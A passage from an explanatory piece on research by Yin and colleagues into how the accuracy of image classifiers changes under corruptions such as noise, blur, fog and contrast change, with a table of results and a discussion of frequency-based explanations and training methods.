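| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| Changed contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

Relative to a photograph's own spectrum, noise and blur mainly affect the high frequencies, whereas fog and changes of contrast mainly affect the low ones. The three methods that shift a network towards low frequencies improved accuracy on the noise and blur in the table and reduced it on fog and contrast. The adversarially trained network's average accuracy was almost four points higher than the standard network's, but its error was 8% higher when Yin and colleagues took the ratio of the two networks'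 errors for each disturbance and averaged the ratios.

AutoAugment did better than standard training on 14 of the 15 disturbances, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on ordinary pictures, not to favour any frequency band.

Yin and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness to fog by training a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves but worse at recognising objects in fog. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the standard network. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but can't do the same with the low frequencies that make up most of a photograph.
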